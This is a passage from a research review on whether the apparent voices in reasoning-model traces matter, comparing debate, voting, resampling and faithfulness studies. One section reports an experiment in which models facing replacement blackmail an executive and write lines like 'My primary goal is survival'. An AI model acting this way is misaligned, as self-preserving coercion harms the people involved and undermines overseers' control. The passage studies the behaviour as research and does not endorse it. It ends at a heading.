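A fair comparison also has to give both sides the same number of tokens. Going by the average lengths that Li and colleagues measured, one QwQ trace is about as long as 18 answers from Qwen-2.5-32B. A long trace should therefore be compared with a vote among as many short ones as fit in the same number of tokens, preferably from the same model.

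Most of the relevant evidence comes from multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer separately, read one another's answers, revise their own and finally vote. Because the speakers are separate copies, researchers can easily remove the exchange and keep the rest. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) did this with five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote on the agents' first answers 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote also took less computation because it skipped the rounds of revision.

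Debate beat voting on some benchmarks, but the results depend heavily on the scoring. On a set of school mathematics problems, voting beat two-round debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. When Choi and colleagues switched to the method earlier researchers had used to extract final answers from the text, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, matched the budgets more closely. For each of 23 open-weight models, they compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine independent samples. Averaged over four tasks, one agent scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate still used 3.4 times as many in total because agents repeatedly read one another's answers.

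Their experiment with personas bears on whether debate is useful because its characters differ. Giving three agents nearly identical personas lowered scores by 4.2 to 7.3 points on the three tasks with room for improvement. Making the personas as different as possible recovered some of the loss, but these teams still averaged less than teams with no personas. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the voices in traces do separate work, because an assigned persona differs from a perspective that a model develops in training.

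*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) came closest to the splicing test. Teams of ten agents revised their answers under three conditions. On hard arithmetic with Qwen2.5-7B, teams scored 58.8% when agents saw each other's reasoning on the same problem, 63.2% when they saw reasoning spliced in from unrelated problems, and 61.0% when they saw only their own previous answer. One agent answering once scored 25.6%. The unrelated reasoning was still coherent mathematics and might have helped a little by example, as the researchers point out. However, agents who saw only their own previous answer also did better than those who saw reasoning on the same problem.

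The most relevant result for a single trace is in *Think More or Read More?* (2026), which compares debate with one long chain of thought using the same number of tokens. On school mathematics, debate scored 93.7% against 88.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, and 91.4% against 81.5% with Falcon3-7B. But voting without any messages had the same advantage over the single chain, so the gain came from having several attempts, and communication added little. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) similarly reports that debate beats voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

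These are mostly small instruction-following models that did not learn to reason at length, and separate agents differ from voices in one text. A later voice in a trace sees everything written before it, so its attempt isn't independent, which could spread an error or help catch one. Nobody appears to have compared traces with many apparent voices against votes among one-voice traces from the same model, using the same total number of tokens. If the votes did as well, the exchange between voices would look unnecessary. If the long traces did better, the voices would be only one possible reason, because some problems need a long chain of dependent steps that no number of short attempts can replace.

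### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation for their results. In it, an agent's belief is like an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The chance that the agent gives an answer equals the share of balls in that answer's colour. After each round the agent adds one ball for every answer it saw, including its own.

Say the urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, and five identical agents all see one another. Each is right with probability 0.6, so on average three of the five new balls are for the right answer. The urn then holds six out of ten, and the probability is still 0.6. In general, if the urn holds $S$ balls, a share $p_t$ of them for the right answer, and the agent sees $n$ answers, then

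$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}] = \frac{S\,p_t + n\,p_t}{S + n} = p_t$$

Such a sequence is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. A particular debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but the average over many debates does not change.

The theorem concerns an individual agent's belief, and the team's vote can still change. In the urn example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a vote after one exchange. The exchange makes all five agents lean the same way, so their errors cancel less often.

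The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees. This holds if identical agents all see one another, but it can fail if each agent sees only its neighbours in a line or a ring. The urn is a more questionable assumption, because an agent adds a ball for each answer and ignores the reasons given for it. A good argument can't persuade such an agent, so the model nearly assumes that argument is useless.

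The data fit the theorem only loosely. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat across rounds, which was true on most benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell steadily from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5. They also showed that a bias towards the truth changes the outcome. When they froze every agent that reached the right answer, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds of debate rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. Freezing agents this way requires an answer key, so the result shows only how much accuracy would improve if agents always stopped revising once they reached the right answer.

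Later theoretical work mostly accepts the theorem but changes the assumptions of the urn model. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents weigh answers by confidence, and if confidence correlates with correctness, the expected belief in the correct answer rises from round to round. Starting with more varied answers improves the initial odds, but this alone doesn't change the expected belief in later rounds. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) has each agent privately critique what it has read, and training can make these critiques favour the correct answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the first vote under different assumptions.

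In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that whether real models behave like urns depends on the model. Qwen2.5-3B gained nothing over voting from further rounds, as the theorem predicts, but the newer Qwen3-4B kept a steady gain. At what they call a unified computation budget, ordinary debate with Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8%, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 samples. But 2.5 points of that 3.2-point difference come from one set of 60 moral questions, on which voting scored 30% and debate 50%.

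They also tested the weakest assumption directly. In cases where some first answers were right and others wrong, they showed an agent another agent's reasoning with every stated answer removed. For both models and both datasets, the agent favoured the right answer more after reading correct reasoning than after reading wrong reasoning of equal length. The smallest average gap was 2.01 in log-probability, which multiplies the odds by about 7.5. So these agents respond to reasons and don't merely count answers.

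Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents are sensitive to truth, which goes a little far. An agent that believed whatever it last read would show the same gap, because correct reasoning would move it toward the right answer and wrong reasoning would move it away. Showing that debate should help on average requires evidence that correct arguments sway agents more than wrong ones do. The same comparison would be useful inside a trace, where an experimenter could replace a sound objection with an equally confident unsound one.

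### Tests for coordination beyond coincidence

A group might coordinate without becoming more accurate. A vote would not detect this, but information theory offers a way to look for it. If two fair coins are tossed, seeing one tells you nothing about whether they match, but seeing both gives you the answer. Researchers call this kind of information synergy. If the two coins always landed the same way, each would carry the same information about how they landed, which is called redundancy.

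Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose synergy as the criterion for saying that a whole exceeds its parts. For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, the total information splits into four pieces:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Red is the information that both sources carry, each Un is the information that only one source carries, and Syn is the information that neither carries alone. In the coin example, Red and both Un terms are zero, and Syn is one bit.

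*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied this to groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent names a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk to each other, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth around the target. They do better if some change their numbers while others keep theirs. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions: with plain instructions, with a different persona for each agent, and with personas plus an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

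One test asks whether the group's error $V$ predicts its own next value better than all the separate guesses $X_k$ do when their predictive information is added up:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

A positive score indicates synergy. Another test measures the information about two agents' next pair of guesses that their current guesses provide together but neither provides alone.

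Estimates like these tend to be too high when data are scarce, so the conclusions depend heavily on the baselines. Riedl shuffled guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the round's total but destroys any stable roles. He also shuffled blocks of rounds in time, which breaks up longer sequences of mutual adjustment. For a third baseline, he simulated naive agents that each carry out the same mechanical search without coordinating, then measured how far the real groups departed from them as evidence of synergy.

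The typical group scored above its time-shuffled baseline in all three conditions, but the evidence from individual groups was weak. On the test of the group's error, only about 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, although the combined test was highly significant.

The choice of null also changed the conclusion. Riedl ran a version of the two-agent test that sorted guesses into three bins. After a simple time trend was removed, the groups with plain instructions and the groups with personas showed synergy, but those told to think about others did not (p = 0.991). When the naive agents served as the null instead, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl reasonably considers the naive agents the stricter test, since they reproduce what happens when everyone only follows the feedback. Success rates did not differ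 significantly between the three conditions, so this coordination didn't by itself make a group better at the game.

Such tests would need several changes before they could be applied to the voices in one trace. Riedl's agents exist before anyone measures them, but a judge creates the voices by dividing the text by role, so any measure would find them different. Researchers would need to divide the text on some independent basis, or fix the rules for dividing it on one set of traces and test them on another.

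Timing is another obstacle, because all ten agents guess in every round but only one voice at a time has a turn in a trace, and each voice would need a value at every step. Researchers could stop the trace after each turn and record the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer, but this gives a single value for the whole model. Separate values would probably have to come from activations, and researchers would first have to show that something in the activations corresponds to each voice.

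A single trace has too few turns for reliable estimates, so researchers would have to pool many traces. They would then be assuming that the "verifier" in one trace is the same voice as the "verifier" in the next, which is part of what they are trying to establish.

The baselines carry over more easily. Swapping voice labels among the turns of a trace would correspond to swapping guesses among agents. Researchers could replace the naive agents with a simulated single solver that moves between exploring, calculating and checking about as often as reasoning models did in Li and colleagues' study. The voices would have to show more synergy than this solver.

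Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, since two lines of one person's proof can jointly imply something that neither implies alone. Riedl and Rosas stress that the theory doesn't specify what to treat as the parts, the target or the timescale. They describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues that found synergy between attention heads, concentrated in the middle layers of several language models, but attention heads aren't voices. Riedl and Rosas also conjecture that writing out a chain of thought moves joint processing out of the network and into the text. If so, reasoning models should show less synergy within each pass than ordinary models, and a search of the activations alone could miss coordination in the text. Nobody appears to have run a synergy test on the voices in a trace, either in the text or in the activations.

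## Deleting and resampling parts of a trace

The most direct way to test whether a voice affects the answer is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have often removed single sentences and words, but apparently never a whole voice. Their results seem to conflict. Some found that sentences expressing doubt are among the most influential in a trace, while others found that banning words like "Wait" barely reduced accuracy.

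### Why deleting a sentence is a poor test

In the invented Countdown trace from the first section, a hasty voice offers 25 + 3 + 4 and a careful one replies, "Wait, that leaves out the 30". If we delete the reply, keep everything else and ask the model for its answer, the answer will almost certainly be right, because the rest of the trace still contains the correct solution. The reply may well have led to that solution, but the model can now answer without it.

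*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports this problem among its negative results. Altering or removing one step at a time revealed little about what each step did, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps.

We could instead cut the trace just before the reply and let the model write the rest. But the model's next sentence might be "Hang on, we haven't used the 30". The content we removed would then be back, and we might wrongly conclude it had never mattered.

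Another problem with editing by hand is that it can introduce "off-policy" text, which the model would have been unlikely to write at that point. The model may ignore or contradict such text, and then the experiment mostly measures how the model handles odd text. Deletion can cause the same problem by joining two sentences that the model would never have put next to each other.

Resampling avoids most of these difficulties. The researcher has the model continue many times from the same point, then compares the continuations that start with the sentence of interest to those that start differently. The text and activations are identical up to that point, so the two groups differ only because of the random choice of tokens, which makes the comparison much like a randomised experiment.

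### Which sentences matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, which was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o labelled every sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, computing, checking, or "uncertainty management", which covers confusion and backtracking.

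Their main measure is counterfactual importance. For a sentence $S_i$, they sampled 100 continuations (rollouts) that keep the sentence and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes some other sentence $T_i$ in its place. Often $T_i$ only rephrases $S_i$. They therefore kept only the rollouts in which the two differ in meaning, written $T_i \not\approx S_i$, judging this by the similarity of their embeddings. The importance is then

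$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

where $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer when the sentence stays and $A'_{S_i}$ the final answer when the model replaces it. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

For example, if the model reaches the right answer 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, and only one wrong answer is possible, the sentence's importance is $0.4\ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6\ln(0.6/0.2) \approx 0.38$. The measure ignores the direction of the change, so a sentence that lowers accuracy can score as high as one that raises it.

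Sentences that plan or manage uncertainty scored higher than those that recall facts or compute. A cruder method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranked computation highest. One of the traces shows why the two methods disagree. The question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. The model was on course to answer 20 until sentence 13, where it proposed converting the number to decimal. After that sentence, its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't detect the change, because the model has chosen a better method but not yet carried it out.

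Bogdan and colleagues' second method measures attention. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The heads that did this most on half of the problems also tended to do it on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). They attended most to planning, uncertainty and checking sentences, and disabling them lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads did. However, attention alone doesn't prove influence, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's position in the trace also affects its attention scores.

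For the third method, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. In the binary-digits trace, this linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 (sentence 12) to the discovery that 19 and 20 conflict (sentence 43) and to the explanation that leading zeros don't count (sentence 66). This looks a lot like a disagreement that gets settled, but the method only links sentences to each other and doesn't show that the two sides come from different sources.

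The three methods agree only modestly. Across sentences, the rank correlation of resampling averaged 0.22 with receiver-head attention and 0.20 with blocked attention. Blocking attention also puts the model in conditions that never occur in normal use. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the blocking method handles only one sentence at a time. If either of two sentences is enough to trigger a correction, blocking either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless.

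Still, sentences that redirect the reasoning ranked highest by more than one method. A reader would probably attribute many of them to an objecting voice. But planning sentences ranked equally high, and they don't require a second speaker.

### Content that comes back

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with the problem of content returning after its removal. They resample from the target sentence, search the new text for its closest match, and resample again from there if the match is too similar. The number of rounds before the content stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then define a stricter importance score, which uses only rollouts where nothing similar appears at any later position $j$:

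$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Macar and colleagues tried this on a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company is about to wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Reasoning models given this scenario sometimes decide to blackmail the executive. For each of four models, they took 20 traces that ended that way. Ordinary counterfactual importance was roughly the same for every kind of sentence. Under the stricter score, planning sentences stood out, while statements about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Those statements were also the easiest to remove and disappeared after about one to four rounds.

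Lines like "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect on what the models did, even though they sound more like a character speaking than almost anything in a mathematics trace. How much a sentence sounds like someone speaking is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects a model's behavior. Macar and colleagues caution that they examined only text, and that something like self-preservation could still operate inside a model without depending on these sentences.

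The stricter score could be biased when applied to voices because it selects rollouts by what happens later in them. Rollouts in which checking never returns may be those where the problem was easy for the model, so their accuracy would be high for reasons unrelated to the missing checks. Removing the content each time it returns, and keeping every rollout, would avoid this bias.

Macar and colleagues also measured how much off-policy text distorts results. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or a change of approach into the blackmail traces. Off-policy sentences, which were written by people or taken from other models or contexts, had effects close to zero. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Models continued as if nothing had been inserted after 25% to 28% of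 the off-policy sentences, but after only 11% of their own.

Their results for mathematics are less clear. The model ignored 32% of its own resampled sentences but only 9% of the handwritten ones, and the handwritten ones changed its plan more often (65% against 55%). Its own sentences still had a slightly larger effect size. So the case against handwritten edits is strong for decisions like blackmail but much weaker for mathematics, which supplies most of the evidence on voices.

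*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) combines the two approaches by replacing a step with a corrupted one and letting the model continue freely. The model often recovered, which suggests that many steps are redundant, but the experiment covered only ten questions.

### Steps the model writes but does not use

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, asked whether a model makes use of a given step when it answers. They stop the trace after the step, add "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer the model gives after its full trace. Then they change the numbers in the step slightly and see how far that probability moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The True-Thinking Score is the average of the two movements:

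$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

Here $y^*$ is the answer, $s$ is the step, $C$ is the steps before it, and a prime marks the altered version. The first term shows whether the model needs the step when everything else is intact. The second shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are unreliable.

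The second term makes the score fairer to checks than simple truncation is. For example, using invented probabilities, altering the line "8 × 4 = 32" at the end of the intact Countdown trace might lower the probability of the answer only from 0.97 to 0.95, since the model has already worked everything out. With the earlier numbers scrambled, the probability might be 0.55 with the line intact and 0.15 with it altered. The score is then (0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21, although the check had almost no effect on the answer in the trace as written.

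In the May 2026 version of the paper, Zhao, Sun and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

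"Decorative" is too strong for some of these steps. The score depends on forcing an immediate answer, and that method missed sentence 13 in the binary-digits trace. A step that leads the model towards a better approach could score near zero and still determine the outcome. The pruning result has a similar limit. It shows that the model can do without the pruned steps once the whole trace exists, but the model might not have found the useful steps without first writing the others.

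Zhao, Sun and colleagues collected cases in which a model wrote a correct check of its reasoning but then followed an earlier mistake anyway. They subtracted the average activations of low-scoring steps from those of high-scoring steps to get a direction in activation space. Adding this direction while the model processed its own check corrected up to about 51% of those cases. So a checking voice in a trace can be right without affecting what the model does next, and changing the activations can make it take effect.

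They tested the same direction on steps with altered numbers. When a distilled 7-billion-parameter model had ignored such a step and answered correctly, adding the direction made it answer wrongly in 55% of cases on one competition benchmark, compared with 4% for a random direction of the same size. When a step had misled the model, subtracting the direction restored the right answer in 56% of cases, compared with 27% for a random direction. There is therefore better evidence that the direction can make a model use a step than that it can make a model disregard one. All these figures are for whichever layer worked best. The direction also concerns only whether the model uses a step, not whose voice the step is in.

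### Banning "Wait"

A simpler intervention is to stop the model from writing certain words at all, by setting their probability to practically zero. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "check", "maybe" and several others. This is how accuracy changed on three sets of competition problems, from easiest to hardest:

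| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% |

The traces became 13% to 31% shorter, and most of the differences in accuracy were small. An AIME set has 30 problems, so over five runs a two-point change means three answers out of 150. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports similar results for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, which lost little accuracy and used about 1,000 fewer tokens per response. It also reports that inserting a single "wait" made further ones about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions. Several "waits" in a row may therefore come from a single hesitation, which is another reason not to count each as a new objection.

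The models kept checking their work when the words were banned. In one example that Wang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B still discarded an invalid root and tested its solution in both original equations, but it no longer derived the same algebra five times. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) also found that models kept verifying and revising without the usual markers.

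Because any ban disturbs a model's writing, they also banned random words and words matched for frequency as controls. A 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 23.4% on AIME 2024 with the markers banned, compared with 20.1% and 20.5% for the two controls and 21.6% with no ban. The markers seem, if anything, easier to do without than other words. However, the list of "markers" also includes "I", "we", "let" and "using", so the ban tests a broad informal style more than dialogue.

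Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng also cut every response off at 4,096 tokens. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, QwQ-32B averaged over 14,000 tokens on the same AIME problems. If many responses were cut off before reaching an answer, anything that shortened them would raise the score, even if it made the reasoning slightly worse.

This could explain a disagreement between the two studies. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens and found that some distilled models did depend on the words. Banning the words lowered the scores of the smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to copy traces learns the words as part of the structure of reasoning, so removing them disrupts the rest of the reasoning. If so, "Wait" helps produce a correction in these models, much as the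 "useful patterns of speech" explanation in the first section predicts.

Other models do well at mathematics while almost never writing "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that rarely write the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed almost absent. "Hmm", "let me check" and similar phrases did not replace it. One of the resulting models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, scored 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. A model with the same base that had trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 89.5% and wrote it 3.25 times per thousand tokens. The two models were trained very differently, and MATH-500 is no longer a hard test, but a model can evidently become good at these problems without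 writing as if it were talking to itself.

### Does reflection change the answer?

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied traces without altering them, to see whether models change their answers. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, marked every possible final answer, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

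These percentages make reflection look less useful than it is, because most first answers were already right. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Reflection therefore cut the error rate from 19.1% to 15.3%, a net reduction of about a fifth. That is a modest but real contribution for a checker, although it takes a lot of computation.

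d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of a trace. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and had GPT-4o search over a million traces for such shifts. In the main model, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44%.

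This comparison is misleading because more than four-fifths of the shifts came from the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. The comparison is more informative for mathematics alone, where 14.4% of traces with a shift were right, compared with 32.7% of the others. Adjusting for which problem the model was working on reduced the gap to about 8 percentage points. As with the conflicts that Kim and colleagues counted, the shifts may be a result of the model's difficulty with a problem rather than the cause of it.

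After the model had answered, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked it again with a cue beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right answers becoming wrong. The experiment compares a first attempt with a cued second attempt, so it can't separate the effect of the cue from the effect of trying again. They conclude that spontaneous shifts are mostly a symptom of instability but that prompting a model to reconsider can help.

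### How backtracking can matter when "Wait" doesn't

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover mostly different parts of the trace. Bogdan and colleagues studied sentences before the model had settled on an answer, and dropped everything after the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed. Kang and colleagues counted only what came after a first answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) draws the same distinction within single traces. Some "waits" come before the jump in the answer's probability and reopen the reasoning, while others come after it and only double-check. Early backtracking could therefore be important even if nearly all later backtracking is redundant.

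The studies also removed different things. Resampling with a filter for meaning removes a sentence's content, so the model has to continue without the doubt that sentence expressed. A model banned from writing "Wait" can still express the same doubt in other words, and often does. Together, the results suggest that the content of an objection matters more than its conversational opening, at least in models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Testing this properly requires rewriting a trace so that only the style changes.

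The choice of problems also contributes, because Bogdan and colleagues picked ones that the model gets right about half the time, where one good decision can easily change the outcome. On a benchmark where a model already scores above 90%, even a voice that raised excellent objections would rarely have an error to correct.

### Removing a whole voice

None of these experiments removes an entire voice. A voice's turns may be spread over the whole trace, and if one turn is deleted, another may have the same effect, so a proper test would remove all of that voice's turns.

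If the voices in a trace do separate work, removing one should increase one type of error, and removing another should increase a different type. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. For example, some patients with brain damage understand speech well but struggle to produce it. These patients alone don't prove that the two abilities are separate, because producing speech might be harder and so suffer first from any damage. But other patients speak fluently and understand poorly, which rules out that explanation.

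Countdown would suit this well. A judge might read many traces and split the careful voice into a "checker", which redoes sums, and a "reader", which goes back to the rules. A program can easily distinguish sum errors, where the final expression doesn't equal the target, from rule errors, where it does but leaves out or repeats a number. Both voices verify, so a difference between them would be more interesting than, for example, the difference between calculating and verifying.

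The experiment could run as follows:

1. Researchers write rules for recognising each voice using one set of traces, then have people confirm that the rules work on another set.
2. They collect partial traces that contain either a sum error or a rule error that the model has not yet noticed.
3. The model continues each trace one sentence at a time. Whenever a sentence belongs to the checker, the researchers discard it and sample again from the same point, until the model writes something else. They do this to the end of the trace.
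4. They repeat the procedure with the reader, and with control text that belongs to neither voice.
5. A program counts how many of the original errors survive into the final answer.

*FoE* (2026) treats a reflection as one unbroken span of self-checking or self-doubt and records the text just before it, where resampling should start. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) labels a step as reflection only if it refers to the model's own reasoning, so words like "so" or "think" aren't enough. People should still check the labels, because Kou and colleagues found that trends in revision can reverse when automated judges do the labelling instead of humans.

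Starting from traces that contain errors gives the voices something to catch. Kou and colleagues do this by inserting an arithmetic error into a correct partial solution and recording whether the model writes a word like "wait" within two sentences. They run the same test without the error, which shows how often the model raises a false alarm. The difference gives a measure of sensitivity,

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

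where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A model that objects to 60% of errors and 20% of correct steps has a $d'$ of about 1.10. One that objects to 90% of errors but also to 60% of correct steps has a $d'$ of about 1.03, so it objects far more often but is no better at telling the two apart. A voice ought to pass this test before anyone calls it a checker. For the deletion experiment, errors that the model made by itself would be better than inserted ones, which are off-policy.

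The control text needs the most care because removing any large part of a trace may do damage, and interventions on reflection tend to remove other text too. *ReflCtrl* (2025), which suppresses reflection by altering activations, cut reflective text by 75% to 85% but also cut the remaining text by 34% to 44%. The control should therefore remove as many tokens as the checker would have written.

The control deletion should also remove equally informative text, since deleting a restatement of the problem is not a fair comparison for deleting a check that turns up something new. A rough measure of how informative a passage is would be the sum of the negative log probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. A repeated calculation scores low on this measure and a new observation scores high. Matching passages by their effect on the answer would defeat the purpose, because the experiment is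 trying to compare those effects.

The following results are invented. Each cell is the share of errors that survive, out of 200 traces on different puzzles.

| Text removed | Sum errors that survive | Rule errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Control text | 24% | 23% |
| All of the checker's turns | 52% | 26% |
| All of the reader's turns | 27% | 49% |

Compared with the control, removing the checker adds 28 points to sum errors and only 3 to rule errors. Removing the reader adds 3 points to sum errors and 26 to rule errors. To test the whole pattern, we add the difference between the two removals for sum errors (52 − 27 = 25) to the opposite difference for rule errors (49 − 26 = 23). The total is 48 points, with a standard error of about 6.7 and a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 61. Each difference is also clear by itself, which a double dissociation requires.

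If removing the checker instead raised both kinds of error to about 50% and removing the reader did nothing, only the checker would be useful for catching errors. If the removals affected only sum errors, rule errors might just be easy to catch by other means. If every removal did about as much damage as the control, the voices would have no special role in the text, although the model might still be checking for errors within its layers.

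Repeated discarding could also distort the results. If the model is so likely to check a sum that it takes 50 attempts to get anything else, the sentence finally kept is one it would hardly ever write, and the trace is off-policy after all. Researchers should report the number of attempts, which is similar to Macar and colleagues' resilience, and check whether the pattern holds where few attempts were needed.

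Even the invented result above would fit a single solver with two habits, redoing sums and rereading the rules. As with the episode labels in the second section, evidence for separate voices would have to include an effect that the activities alone don't explain. One test would be to find passages where the reader voice redoes a sum, and see whether removing them has the same effect as removing the checker voice's sums.

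## Rewording a trace while keeping its content

A paraphrase control rewrites the trace as a flat monologue that keeps every proposal, check and correction, as described in the first section, and the model then continues from the rewrite. If accuracy falls, the conversational form may have mattered, but the rewrite may also have lost content or forced the model into a style it handles badly.

### The first tests

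*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) used paraphrasing as one of four tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant that predates today's reasoning models. The assistant answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing about four sentences of reasoning for each question.

In the truncation test, they cut the working short and asked for an answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the working changed the answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. Inserting an error into one sentence ranked the tasks in almost the same order. In a third test they replaced the working with rows of dots, which did not raise accuracy, so extra tokens alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning. (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single "..." for this test,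 because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.)

In the paraphrase test, another model reworded the beginning of the reasoning trace without seeing the question, and the assistant continued from there. The ending was not reworded because it almost always states the answer. Accuracy closely matched that of the original trace on almost every task.

This is only weak evidence about voices. Lanham and colleagues were looking for information hidden in the phrasing, and their published example, an even-toned comparison of light and sound, has no second speaker to remove. On seven of the eight tasks, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by less than 5 points or lowered it, so rewording had little benefit to remove. AQuA, where writing out the reasoning added 15 points, is the most informative task. In a footnote, Lanham and colleagues mention an idea closer to this question, that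 a certain style might lead a model to imitate a more careful thinker. They cite earlier evidence against it but did not test it.

### Rewording the traces of reasoning models

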